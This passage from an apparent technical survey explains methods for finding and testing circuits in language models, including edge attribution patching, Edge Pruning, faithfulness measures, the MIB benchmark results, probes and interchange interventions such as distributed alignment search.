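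The large number of sparse features adds less computation than one might expect, because a feature that is inactive on both inputs has a score of zero, and only a small fraction are active at any token. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, 88 out of 10 million were active on average. The greater difficulty is that averaging over pairs tends to lose sparse features that respond to one particular word.

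Reconstruction error limits how much of the behaviour sparse features can explain. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues report an error of 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. For the largest transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's production model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Even a small error can matter, because the missing part may be the part that affects the answer. Error nodes keep this part in the calculation, but they are not directly interpretable.

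The results also depend on the dictionary, which partly determines how many steps a graph shows between the input and the answer. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. The separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of sparse features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the model builds up the signal over several layers.

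For a question such as how the subject's number gets from "keys" to "cabinet", heads and MLPs at separate positions are a sensible first choice because they need no dictionary. Sparse features are more useful once a few components at a few positions stand out and the question is what those components carry. One can then compare the error node's score with the features' scores. If the error accounts for most of a component's score, the evidence supports no location smaller than the whole component.

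## From high-scoring edges to a circuit

Once every edge has a score, we still need to choose a set of edges that works together as a circuit. The simplest approach is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues did. These edges may not form a circuit, because the ranking doesn't ensure that they connect the input to the output. Even a connected set can fail if it omits edges that look unimportant individually but are indispensable together.

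### Edges that lead nowhere

In an invented example, a graph has two routes from the embedding to the logits. One passes through the first MLP and then head H, and the other through head K.

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| H → logits | 0.90 |
| First MLP → H | 0.70 |
| Embedding → K | 0.60 |
| K → logits | 0.10 |
| Embedding → first MLP | 0.05 |

The top three edges contain no complete route from the embedding to the logits. K receives the clean embedding, but its output never reaches the logits. H's output does, but H takes input only from the first MLP, which has no incoming edge in the set. In the circuit test, every excluded edge carries its corrupted value, so the first MLP receives a fully corrupted input and produces its corrupted output.

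Hanna and colleagues prune such dead ends by repeatedly deleting every node that has no parent or no child in the circuit, until none remain. Here, pruning first deletes K and the first MLP. This leaves H without a parent, so H is deleted too, and the circuit is empty. The cause is a single edge, from the embedding to the first MLP, whose score understates its importance.

Hanna and colleagues usually build the circuit with a greedy search rather than by taking the top $n$ edges. The search starts with only the logits. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. Every node therefore has a route to the logits, but not necessarily one from the input. In the example, the first three steps add H → logits, first MLP → H and K → logits. If the search stops there, pruning again leaves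 nothing. The fourth step completes the weak route through K, and only the fifth completes the strong one.

Running the search forwards from the embedding would instead guarantee that every node has a route from the input, but some nodes might have no route to the logits. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected subgraph exactly is NP-hard, which would rule out any algorithm that is fast on all large graphs.

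He and colleagues avoid dead ends by adding whole routes. Their algorithm takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit and adds the longest path from input to output that contains it. In the example, choosing the first edge adds all three edges of the strong route. The resulting circuit needs no pruning, but each choice can also add many low-scoring edges, so the number of chosen edges no longer equals the number of edges in the circuit.

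### The faithfulness score

The circuit test yields a value of the metric, but metrics have different ranges on different tasks. The usual score therefore rescales the result:

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}$$

$M(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit $C$ intact, $M(G)$ is the average for the full model, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the average for the empty circuit, which is the same as running the model on the corrupted inputs. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, $M(G)$ is 0.16 and $M(\varnothing)$ is −0.16. A circuit with a metric of 0.112 therefore has a faithfulness of (0.112 + 0.16)/(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.85. An empty circuit scores 0. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because it leaves out components that oppose that answer.

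Hanna and colleagues choose edges by absolute score because choosing only edges that support the right answer would raise the metric, but the circuit would no longer show how the model behaves.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of every edge. They tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. They wanted circuits that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges (roughly 325 to 650).

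| Task | Example | Clean and corrupted metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" (Mary) | 3.80, 0.03 | Exact patching soon passed 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | 0.88, −3.22 | Exact patching led up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG also passed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "… from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or more) | 0.81, −0.46 | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
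| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | 6.12, −6.72 | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | 0.16, −0.16 | EAP stayed at zero until 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | 0.21, −0.07 | EAP was only halfway there at 2,000 edges |

EAP failed on agreement in the same way as in the five-edge example. It chose many heads without parents, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning removed the entire circuit. At 1,000 edges, 807 survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP again missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly. The failure occurred with both greedy and top-$n$ selection, so it came from the scores rather than the selection method. The complete failure did not occur in GPT-2 XL or Pythia-2.8B, although Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits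 in these models.

On the hypernymy task, EAP-IG with KL divergence as its loss produced a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while neither circuit from exact patching came close. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the better-scoring circuit may have missed important heads that lower the metric, so a high score may not mean that a circuit is complete.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

Recovering a hand-found circuit does not ensure faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the hand-found circuit's nodes. Its faithfulness was 0 on IOI and 0.51 on Greater-Than. On the agreement task, at about 250 edges and above, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was far less faithful than EAP-IG's.

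In the five-edge example, a circuit that lacks only the edge from the embedding to the first MLP still has 80 per cent of the full graph's edges, but it has lost its main route.

Overlap is also symmetric, but one circuit can perform another's task even when the reverse is not true. The nodes of the circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit, which was much larger, had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.86, but this correlation is little help with moderately overlapping pairs, where it is least obvious whether one circuit can perform the other's task.

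A faithful circuit can also have no overlap with the reference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared the top 15 components from several methods with 15 heads of the hand-found IOI circuit. EAP recovered nine of the heads. CD-T, a method that splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts, recovered none, but its selection had a faithfulness of 1.00 under zero ablation, compared with 0.883 for EAP's. CD-T's selection included all 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, which could not count toward the overlap because the reference list contains only heads.

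### Two inputs that can replace each other

A list of top edges can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with connections, as in the OR circuit, where either of two inputs is enough. Let two edges carry $a$ and $b$, and let the metric be

$$M = \min(a + b,\, 1)$$

Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so corrupting only one leaves $M$ at 1, and corrupting both lowers it to 0.

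| | $a$ | $b$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution score, clean gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 (sum) |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 (sum) |

The clean gradient is zero because $a + b = 2$ lies on the flat part of the function. On the joint path, the slope is 1 until each input reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each edge scores −0.5. The two scores add up to the joint effect.

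A search based on exact single-edge effects would discard both edges, so estimating those effects more accurately would not help. A search that scores edges with integrated gradients keeps them both.

The integrated scores still do not determine how many edges to keep, because the two inputs of an AND circuit get −0.5 each, the same as the inputs of an OR circuit. A circuit that keeps only one of the two edges has a faithfulness of 1 for OR and 0 for AND.

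Keeping only $a$ in the OR case gives the smallest faithful circuit, but the circuit is not complete, because it leaves out something the model can use. Corrupting $a$ as well leaves the full model's metric at 1 but reduces the circuit's to 0. Wang and colleagues tested completeness this way, damaging the model and the circuit alike and checking that they still agreed. Hanna and colleagues consider such tests computationally demanding and point out that it is unclear which damage to try.

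Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive the size of the interaction for small changes. If two edges change the input of the same node by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the joint effect minus the two separate effects is approximately

$$\delta_1^\top Q\, \delta_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that input. A score for a single edge has no place for such a term. For larger changes even this formula can fail. In the OR example $Q$ is zero at the clean input, but the interaction is −1.

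Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on small transformers whose circuits are known by construction, and used it to predict the circuits of 16 unseen cases. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. When they removed the connections that let the network combine information about related edges, the median fell only to 0.926. In these models, then, most of the information that identifies a circuit edge was available from the edge itself, though small constructed models may contain less redundancy than trained language models.

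### Learning all the edges together

A more direct response to interactions is to search for the whole set at once. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge from $u$ to $v$ a mask $m_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. Node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{u \to v} \big( m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

This intervention is the same as in the circuit test, except that an edge can be partly in the circuit. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce both the KL divergence from the full model's output and a penalty on the number of edges in the circuit. At the end, thresholding the masks puts each edge either fully in or fully out of the circuit.

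Because all the masks change during training, the gradient for one edge depends on which other edges are currently present. In $\min(a + b,\, 1)$, removing $a$ leaves the output unchanged only if $b$ remains. Setting both masks to ½ would also give an output of 1, and a threshold could then delete both edges. Edge Pruning reduces this risk by drawing the masks at random during training from a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 and 1.

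Bhaskar and colleagues compared the method with ACDC and EAP on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small. The table shows each circuit's KL divergence from the full model on separate test prompts, and each method's running time on one GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | Too slow to run |
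| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

For comparison, a circuit that assigned the two names equal probability would have a divergence of about 0.69. Extra examples did not improve EAP's results at all, so sampling error was not its problem. Edge Pruning was the fastest method on 100,000 examples because its number of training steps was fixed, but EAP does not need that many examples. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG, which had already improved on EAP in several of Hanna and colleagues' tasks.

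Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, namely IOI with a single template and prompts that call for "he" or "she", and it appeared mainly in the smallest circuits. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs.

The method scales to larger models with enough hardware. Using 32 H100 GPUs, Bhaskar and colleagues found a 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating Boolean expressions. The circuit contained less than 0.03 per cent of the model's edges and was 79.25 per cent accurate, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. The method uses much of its memory to store every earlier component's output separately, because each node receives its own mixture of those outputs.

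Edge Pruning optimises almost the same quantity that the faithfulness test measures, so a good score is partly expected. Testing on separate prompts rules out simple memorisation, but the circuit could still reach the right output by a route the full model hardly uses. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

Attribution can shorten the search. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first use EAP with a generous threshold to discard the least promising edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest, using the EAP scores to initialize the masks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at 94 per cent sparsity, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was practically the same (0.188 against 0.190), and the logit difference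 was slightly lower (3.42 against 3.48). EAP alone took four seconds and reached a logit difference of 3.13.

The hybrid kept four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP tends to leave these heads out of small circuits because their individual scores are low. The first threshold matters a great deal, as it does when EAP is combined with ACDC. Gu and colleagues did not tune it, and they tested only this task and model.

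### Two measures over all circuit sizes

A comparison at one circuit size depends on the size chosen. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, MIB, therefore measures faithfulness at a series of sizes. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, explain its two summary measures, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). If $F(p)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $p$ of the edges, then

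$$\text{CPR} = \int F(p)\, dp, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int |1 - F(p)|\, dp$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the full model, while CMD rewards circuits that behave like the model. The benchmark therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR, with supporting edges first, and by absolute score for CMD.

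The benchmark tests circuits containing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the edges, adds the full model, and estimates the area from these points. Three hypothetical methods illustrate how the measures behave when straight lines join the points.

| Circuits at every size up to half the graph | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Match the model | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Have no effect | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Have twice the model's effect | 1.75 | 0.75 |

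Useless circuits get a CPR of 0.25, because the line from half the graph to the full model rises from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen edges get about the same CPR in the benchmark. Circuits that overshoot by a factor of two have an excellent CPR but the same CMD as useless ones.

Both measures give very little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1 per cent of the edges account for less than 1 per cent of the area. A method would have a CMD of 0.03, as good as EAP's result on IOI in GPT-2 small, if its circuits recovered none of the model's performance up to 2 per cent of the edges and all of it from 5 per cent. But it would have failed at every size that Hanna and colleagues were aiming for.

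### Results of the benchmark

The circuit track covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It evaluates GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each on the tasks where the model reaches at least 75 per cent accuracy. The table gives CMD for three combinations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
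|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With integrated gradients, scoring edges gave much better circuits than scoring nodes in all three cases. One reason is that the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node circuit reaches the edge limit with few nodes. However, node attribution with integrated gradients did better on CPR for the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, scoring 1.87 compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

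Mueller and colleagues also varied the replacement value used in scoring: the corrupted activation, the component's mean activation, or a learned constant chosen to disturb the output as little as possible. EAP had a lower CMD with corrupted activations than with means in every combination of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with corrupted activations, 0.29 with means, and 0.30 with learned constants. But the final test always used corrupted activations, so only the scores computed with them matched the test conditions. The result supports using the same replacement value in scoring and testing, but does not show that corrupted activations are best for every purpose.

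The most surprising result is that exact patching had a CMD of 0.49 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, while EAP-IG, which is often described as an approximation to it, had 0.02. Mueller and colleagues caution that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because of the compute it takes, and the added sampling error could explain some of the gap. So could redundant edges, which exact single-edge effects miss and integrated gradients do not. The benchmark does not separate these explanations. Running EAP-IG on the same reduced set of examples would be a simple first step. In GPT-2 small, exact patching was at least as good as its approximations, in line with Hanna and colleagues' result on IOI.

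### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track. The table gives CMD and then CPR for the main methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs (baseline) | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
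| Average of three attribution scores | 0.02, 2.11 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.07, 0.79 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03, 2.37 | 0.02, 1.71 | 0.07, 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| New rules for selecting edges | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02, 2.24 | 0.57, 0.35 | 0.54, 0.45 |

**Ensembles.** In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as starting values for the masks of Edge Pruning, much like the hybrid of Gu and colleagues. The third version averages all four sets of scores. It had the best CPR of the submissions on two of the three combinations and tied for the best on the other. Averaging presumably helps because the methods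 make partly different errors, but it requires running all of them, including Edge Pruning, which is slow.

**Stable signs.** The second team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), worked only on selection. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they noticed that some EAP-IG scores changed sign when they resampled the data. Across ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1 per cent of the edges with non-negligible scores in GPT-2 small on IOI. They therefore computed a 95 per cent interval for each edge and kept only those whose interval lay clearly on one side of zero.

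Their interval is too narrow because the formula divides the spread of an edge's average score across bootstrap samples by the square root of the number of samples. That spread is already an estimate of the sampling error. With ten samples, the interval is about three times too narrow, so the filter keeps edges whose sign is still uncertain.

Ranking by absolute score can fill a small circuit with edges that oppose the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges that most strongly support the right answer, and fill the rest by absolute score. In a circuit of 100 edges with a share of 60%, the 60 strongest supporting edges are added first. The best share differs between tasks and models, so it has to be tuned on validation data.

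**Integer programming.** The greedy search makes one local choice at a time. Nikankin and colleagues instead choose all the edges together by solving

$$\max \sum_e s_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

where $s_e$ is the edge's score in the chosen ranking, $x_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the maximum size. Further constraints require every node in the circuit except the input to have an incoming edge, and every node except the output to have an outgoing one. The graph has no cycles, so following incoming edges backwards from any node must end at the input. Every node therefore lies on a complete route. In the five-edge example with $k = 3$, the solution is the strong route, with a total score of 1.65, where both top-$n$ selection and the greedy search produced nothing.

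In real models, the gain was small. For each measure, Nikankin and colleagues compared their chosen combination of rules with the greedy search on the same six model-task pairs. CMD and CPR each improved in four pairs and got worse in two. The improvements in CMD were all below 5 per cent, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on IOI in GPT-2 small. In the shared task, their submission did clearly worse than the EAP-IG baseline on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

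Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these sets were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues blame inaccurate scores and expect the method to do better once scores improve. Inaccurate scores may be only part of the explanation, because faithfulness is not a sum over edges. When inputs are redundant, even perfectly measured single-edge effects would add up to the wrong total.

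**Path scoring.** Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the embedding to the logits. They start with the change in the first node's output, $\delta_0 = z'_0 - z_0$, and pass it along the path:

$$\delta_i = f_i(x_i + \delta_{i-1}) - f_i(x_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the function of the $i$-th node on the path and $x_i$ is its clean input. Only the final change reaches the logits. By contrast, patching an edge lets the receiving node's altered output spread to everything that reads from it, so the result combines the effects of many paths.

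There are far too many paths to score them all. The search starts at the logits, extends paths backwards, and drops any partial path whose effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that a longer path cannot matter more than the partial path it extends. The assumption fails if two extensions have large effects of opposite sign, because these cancel and the partial path they share seems to have no effect.

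On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5 per cent of the nodes and 47.6 per cent of the edges in the circuit found by hand, and its scores were among the best. In Qwen-2.5, it did little better than random selection. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model. They suggest lowering the threshold, which would take more compute.

Small differences in the shared-task table deserve little weight. Nikankin and colleagues got a CPR of 2.49 when they ran the greedy baseline themselves on IOI in GPT-2 small, higher than any entry in the first column. Differences in the test examples or setup can evidently affect the score more than the choice of method.

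### Results from 2026

One method later scored well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) introduced MAttr, which learns attribution scores through training and uses CPR as its main measure. MAttr led the runner-up on MIB's circuit track by 46 to 343 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. The runner-up had an average CPR of 1.95.

A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested MAttr's released circuits against those of JuntaLearner, a search designed to account for interactions between components. The circuits consisted of heads, MLPs and the embedding, and the test covered all twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr again had the higher CPR, but most of its advantage came from circuits that overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD. Its values of 1 − CMD summed to 9.1 over the twelve combinations, out of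 a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for MAttr.

Circuits with no effect would total about 3 by this count, so MAttr's circuits were further from the model's behaviour than circuits that do nothing. A method that aims for a high CPR can score higher by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, so its circuits may still be a good guide to what helps the model answer correctly. They are a poor choice for explaining why the model isn't more confident or why it sometimes gets the answer wrong.

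## Whether a high-scoring location represents the feature

A component can have a high attribution score without representing grammatical number. For example, it might only raise the logit of "are" after earlier layers have determined that the subject is plural. The score shows that the component matters to the answer, but finding out what it represents takes other experiments.

### Storing, moving and converting number

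In a hypothetical model that completes "The keys on the cabinet", the residual stream at "keys" stores whether the subject is singular or plural after the first few layers. An attention head moves that information from "keys" to "cabinet", where a late MLP converts it into a preference for "are" over "is". The residual stream at "on" may contain the same information, even though no later component uses it to choose the verb.

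The table shows what three methods would ideally find at each site. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from activations.

| Site | Attribution score | Exact patch | Probe for number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores number | Large | Large effect | Accurate |
| Moves number | Large | Large effect | Accurate |
| Converts number into a verb preference | Large | Large effect | Accurate |
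| Contains number that the verb does not depend on | Near zero | No effect | Accurate |

Attribution and patching separate the unused site from the other three but do not distinguish those three from one another. The probe gives the same result at all four sites. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the metric is twice the first coordinate. Switching from a plural clean input to a singular one changes each coordinate by −2. Multiplying that change by the metric's gradient gives a score of −2 × 2 = −4 for the first coordinate and −2 × 0 = 0 for the second, but a probe can recover number perfectly from either.

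Patching layer by layer can distinguish where the subject's number is stored from where it is moved. Overwriting the residual stream at "keys" changes the verb only until the layer where a head reads the number from that position. After that, the patch has to be at "cabinet" to have an effect. The head that moves the number is in the layer where the effective position changes from "keys" to "cabinet".

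To test whether an activation represents the subject's number or a preference for "are", one needs an input for which the two predict different results. "Yesterday the key on the cabinet" calls for "was". If one overwrites the activation at "cabinet" with its value from "The keys on the cabinet", the model should switch to "were" if the activation represents number, whereas the logit of "are" should rise if it represents a preference for "are". The original pair cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in it a plural subject always goes with "are".

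### Probes and unused information

Probes can find information that a model does not use. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113, which does not require $b^2$. Linear and non-linear probes still recovered $b^2$ from its activations with 100 per cent accuracy. The activations identify $b$, so a probe can learn which square belongs to each value.

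Erasing whatever the probe can read, to test whether the model uses it, can give a false positive. Lepori and colleagues erased all linearly readable information about $b^2$, which their model does not use. The model's accuracy still fell, because the erasure also damaged the information about $b$, which the task requires.

Their own method, circuit probing, searches for weights that compute the variable. It freezes the model and learns a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block, so that the block's outputs cluster by the variable's value. A classifier then labels each new output with the value of the nearest example, using one example per value. This classifier has little capacity to learn the variable by itself. Its accuracy for $b^2$ was 54.9 per cent, where chance is 50.

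The method also located subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. In most attention layers, it found neurons whose output at the last word separated singular from plural subjects. Removing those in layer 6 clearly impaired the model's choice between "is" and "are", but the effect was weaker in other layers. Removing equally many random neurons from outside the circuit did not impair the choice. The subject's number can therefore be read from most attention layers in this model, but the choice of verb depends most clearly on layer 6. The team could not find an equivalent agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

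### Attributing a probe's output

A score of zero shows only that a location does not affect the chosen metric. Information about grammatical number at the token "on" might be irrelevant to the verb but matter for a later pronoun. One way to study such information is to replace the metric with the output of a probe.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this with attribution graphs made of transcoder features. For a probe direction $\theta$ and a residual stream vector $x$, their metric is

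$$S = \theta \cdot x$$

In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model continues the report with the harmless word "removed". A graph for the logit of "removed" explains this continuation, while a graph for $S$ explains how the model registers the toxicity.

In Gemma-2-2B, the average toxicity score was 102.5. Removing the sparse features found only in the probe's graph lowered it to 41.3 and never changed the model's top token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the top token every time but changed the toxicity score by only 0.7. The effects were less separate for truthfulness, where the score started at 41.9. Removing the probe-only features lowered it by 12.0 and changed the top token in 25 per cent of cases, while removing the features common to both graphs lowered it by 38.9.

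Part of this separation follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the features, since features missing from the token's graph have little estimated influence on the token. The large fall in the toxicity score is more informative because it shows that much of what the probe detects comes from sparse features that a search based on the next token would miss. The experiment does not show that the model uses the probe's direction.

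### Swapping the value of one variable

The "Yesterday" example uses a stricter kind of test. Researchers write a causal model, a small program whose named variables stand for the steps they think the network takes. They then align one variable with part of an activation, swap its value between two inputs in both the program and the network, and compare the outputs. This is called an interchange intervention.

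For a causal model $\mathcal{H}$ with variable $X$, a network $\mathcal{N}$ and a part $\Pi$ of one activation, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\right]$$

Both run on the base input $b$, with $X$ and $\Pi$ set to the values they have on the source input $c$. The result is the share of pairs in the dataset $D$ for which the two outputs match.

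Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the carry in two-digit addition. Their causal model has a variable that is 1 when the ones digits produce a carry and 0 otherwise. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Take 17 + 25 as the base. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Take 30 + 47 as the source. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. In the causal model, set the carry for 17 + 25 to 0. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the output is 32.
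4. Run the network on 30 + 47 and store the part of the residual stream that supposedly holds the carry, for instance two directions at the second number.
5. Run the network on 17 + 25, overwrite that part with the stored value, and check whether the output is 32.

The answer depends on what the overwritten part actually holds.

| Content of the overwritten part | Expected output for 17 + 25 |
|---|---|
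| Nothing that affects the sum | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The second number, 47 | 64 |
| The whole sum, 77 | 77 |

A high attribution score and a patch that merely lowers the logit of 42 are both compatible with the last three rows. A location passes the interchange test only if patching it makes the model output 32. Because one match could be luck, the benchmark repeats the test over many pairs, including some where both inputs have the same carry and the answer should not change.

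### Finding the part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to swap. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the patched activation is

$$h_b + P P^\top (h_c - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the base and the source. This replaces the component of $h_b$ within the subspace spanned by $P$ and leaves the rest alone. Gradient descent adjusts $P$ so that the patched network gives the causal model's answer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The original method required researchers to choose the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the size as well.

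A simpler option is to learn a mask that selects which of a given set of units to swap. The units can be neurons (here, any single coordinate of a vector), principal components or sparse features. Mueller and colleagues compared these options, training each mask on the same causal model as DAS. The table gives the average accuracy over layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse features | Whole vector |
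|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

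The multiple-choice tasks pose a problem similar to telling grammatical number from a verb preference. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the right answer is D, while the source labels its options P to S and the right answer is Q, the second option. Transferring the answer's position from the source to the base should produce "B", the base's second label, whereas transferring the answer itself should produce "Q". In Gemma-2's best layer, overwriting the whole vector transferred the answer itself in 100 per cent of the colour questions. This is easy at a late site because the patch copies the finished answer. Transferring only the position is harder, and DAS had a clear advantage there.

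The city task also tests whether a swap leaves other attributes unchanged. If the question is which country Paris is in, swapping the continent should not change the answer. Overwriting the whole vector changes every attribute at once, so it does poorly on this test.

DAS usually did best, but it is the only method in the table that learns new directions from the causal model's outputs. Its score therefore indicates what supervision can achieve, but does not show that researchers could have found the same directions without a hypothesis.

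Results for the carry were at chance in Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer explains the difference, since Llama-3.1 treats a multi-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 does not. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures. In either case, a component could still have a high attribution score for addition, so the score alone would not support the claim that the component holds the carry.

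The benchmark also tried to separate two variables in IOI, using the four heads in GPT-2 small that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The best alignment with whole heads assigned the repeated name's position to three heads and its identity to the fourth. Learned directions within the heads fit better, reducing the squared error between the predicted and actual logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. A single score for a head would combine the two variables.

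### Non-linear methods

One team entered this track of the 2025 shared task. Both of its methods extend DAS with non-linear operations during training. One applies the function tanh, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network before the tanh. Arad and colleagues report these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With a network and tanh |
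|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country, Llama-3.1 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
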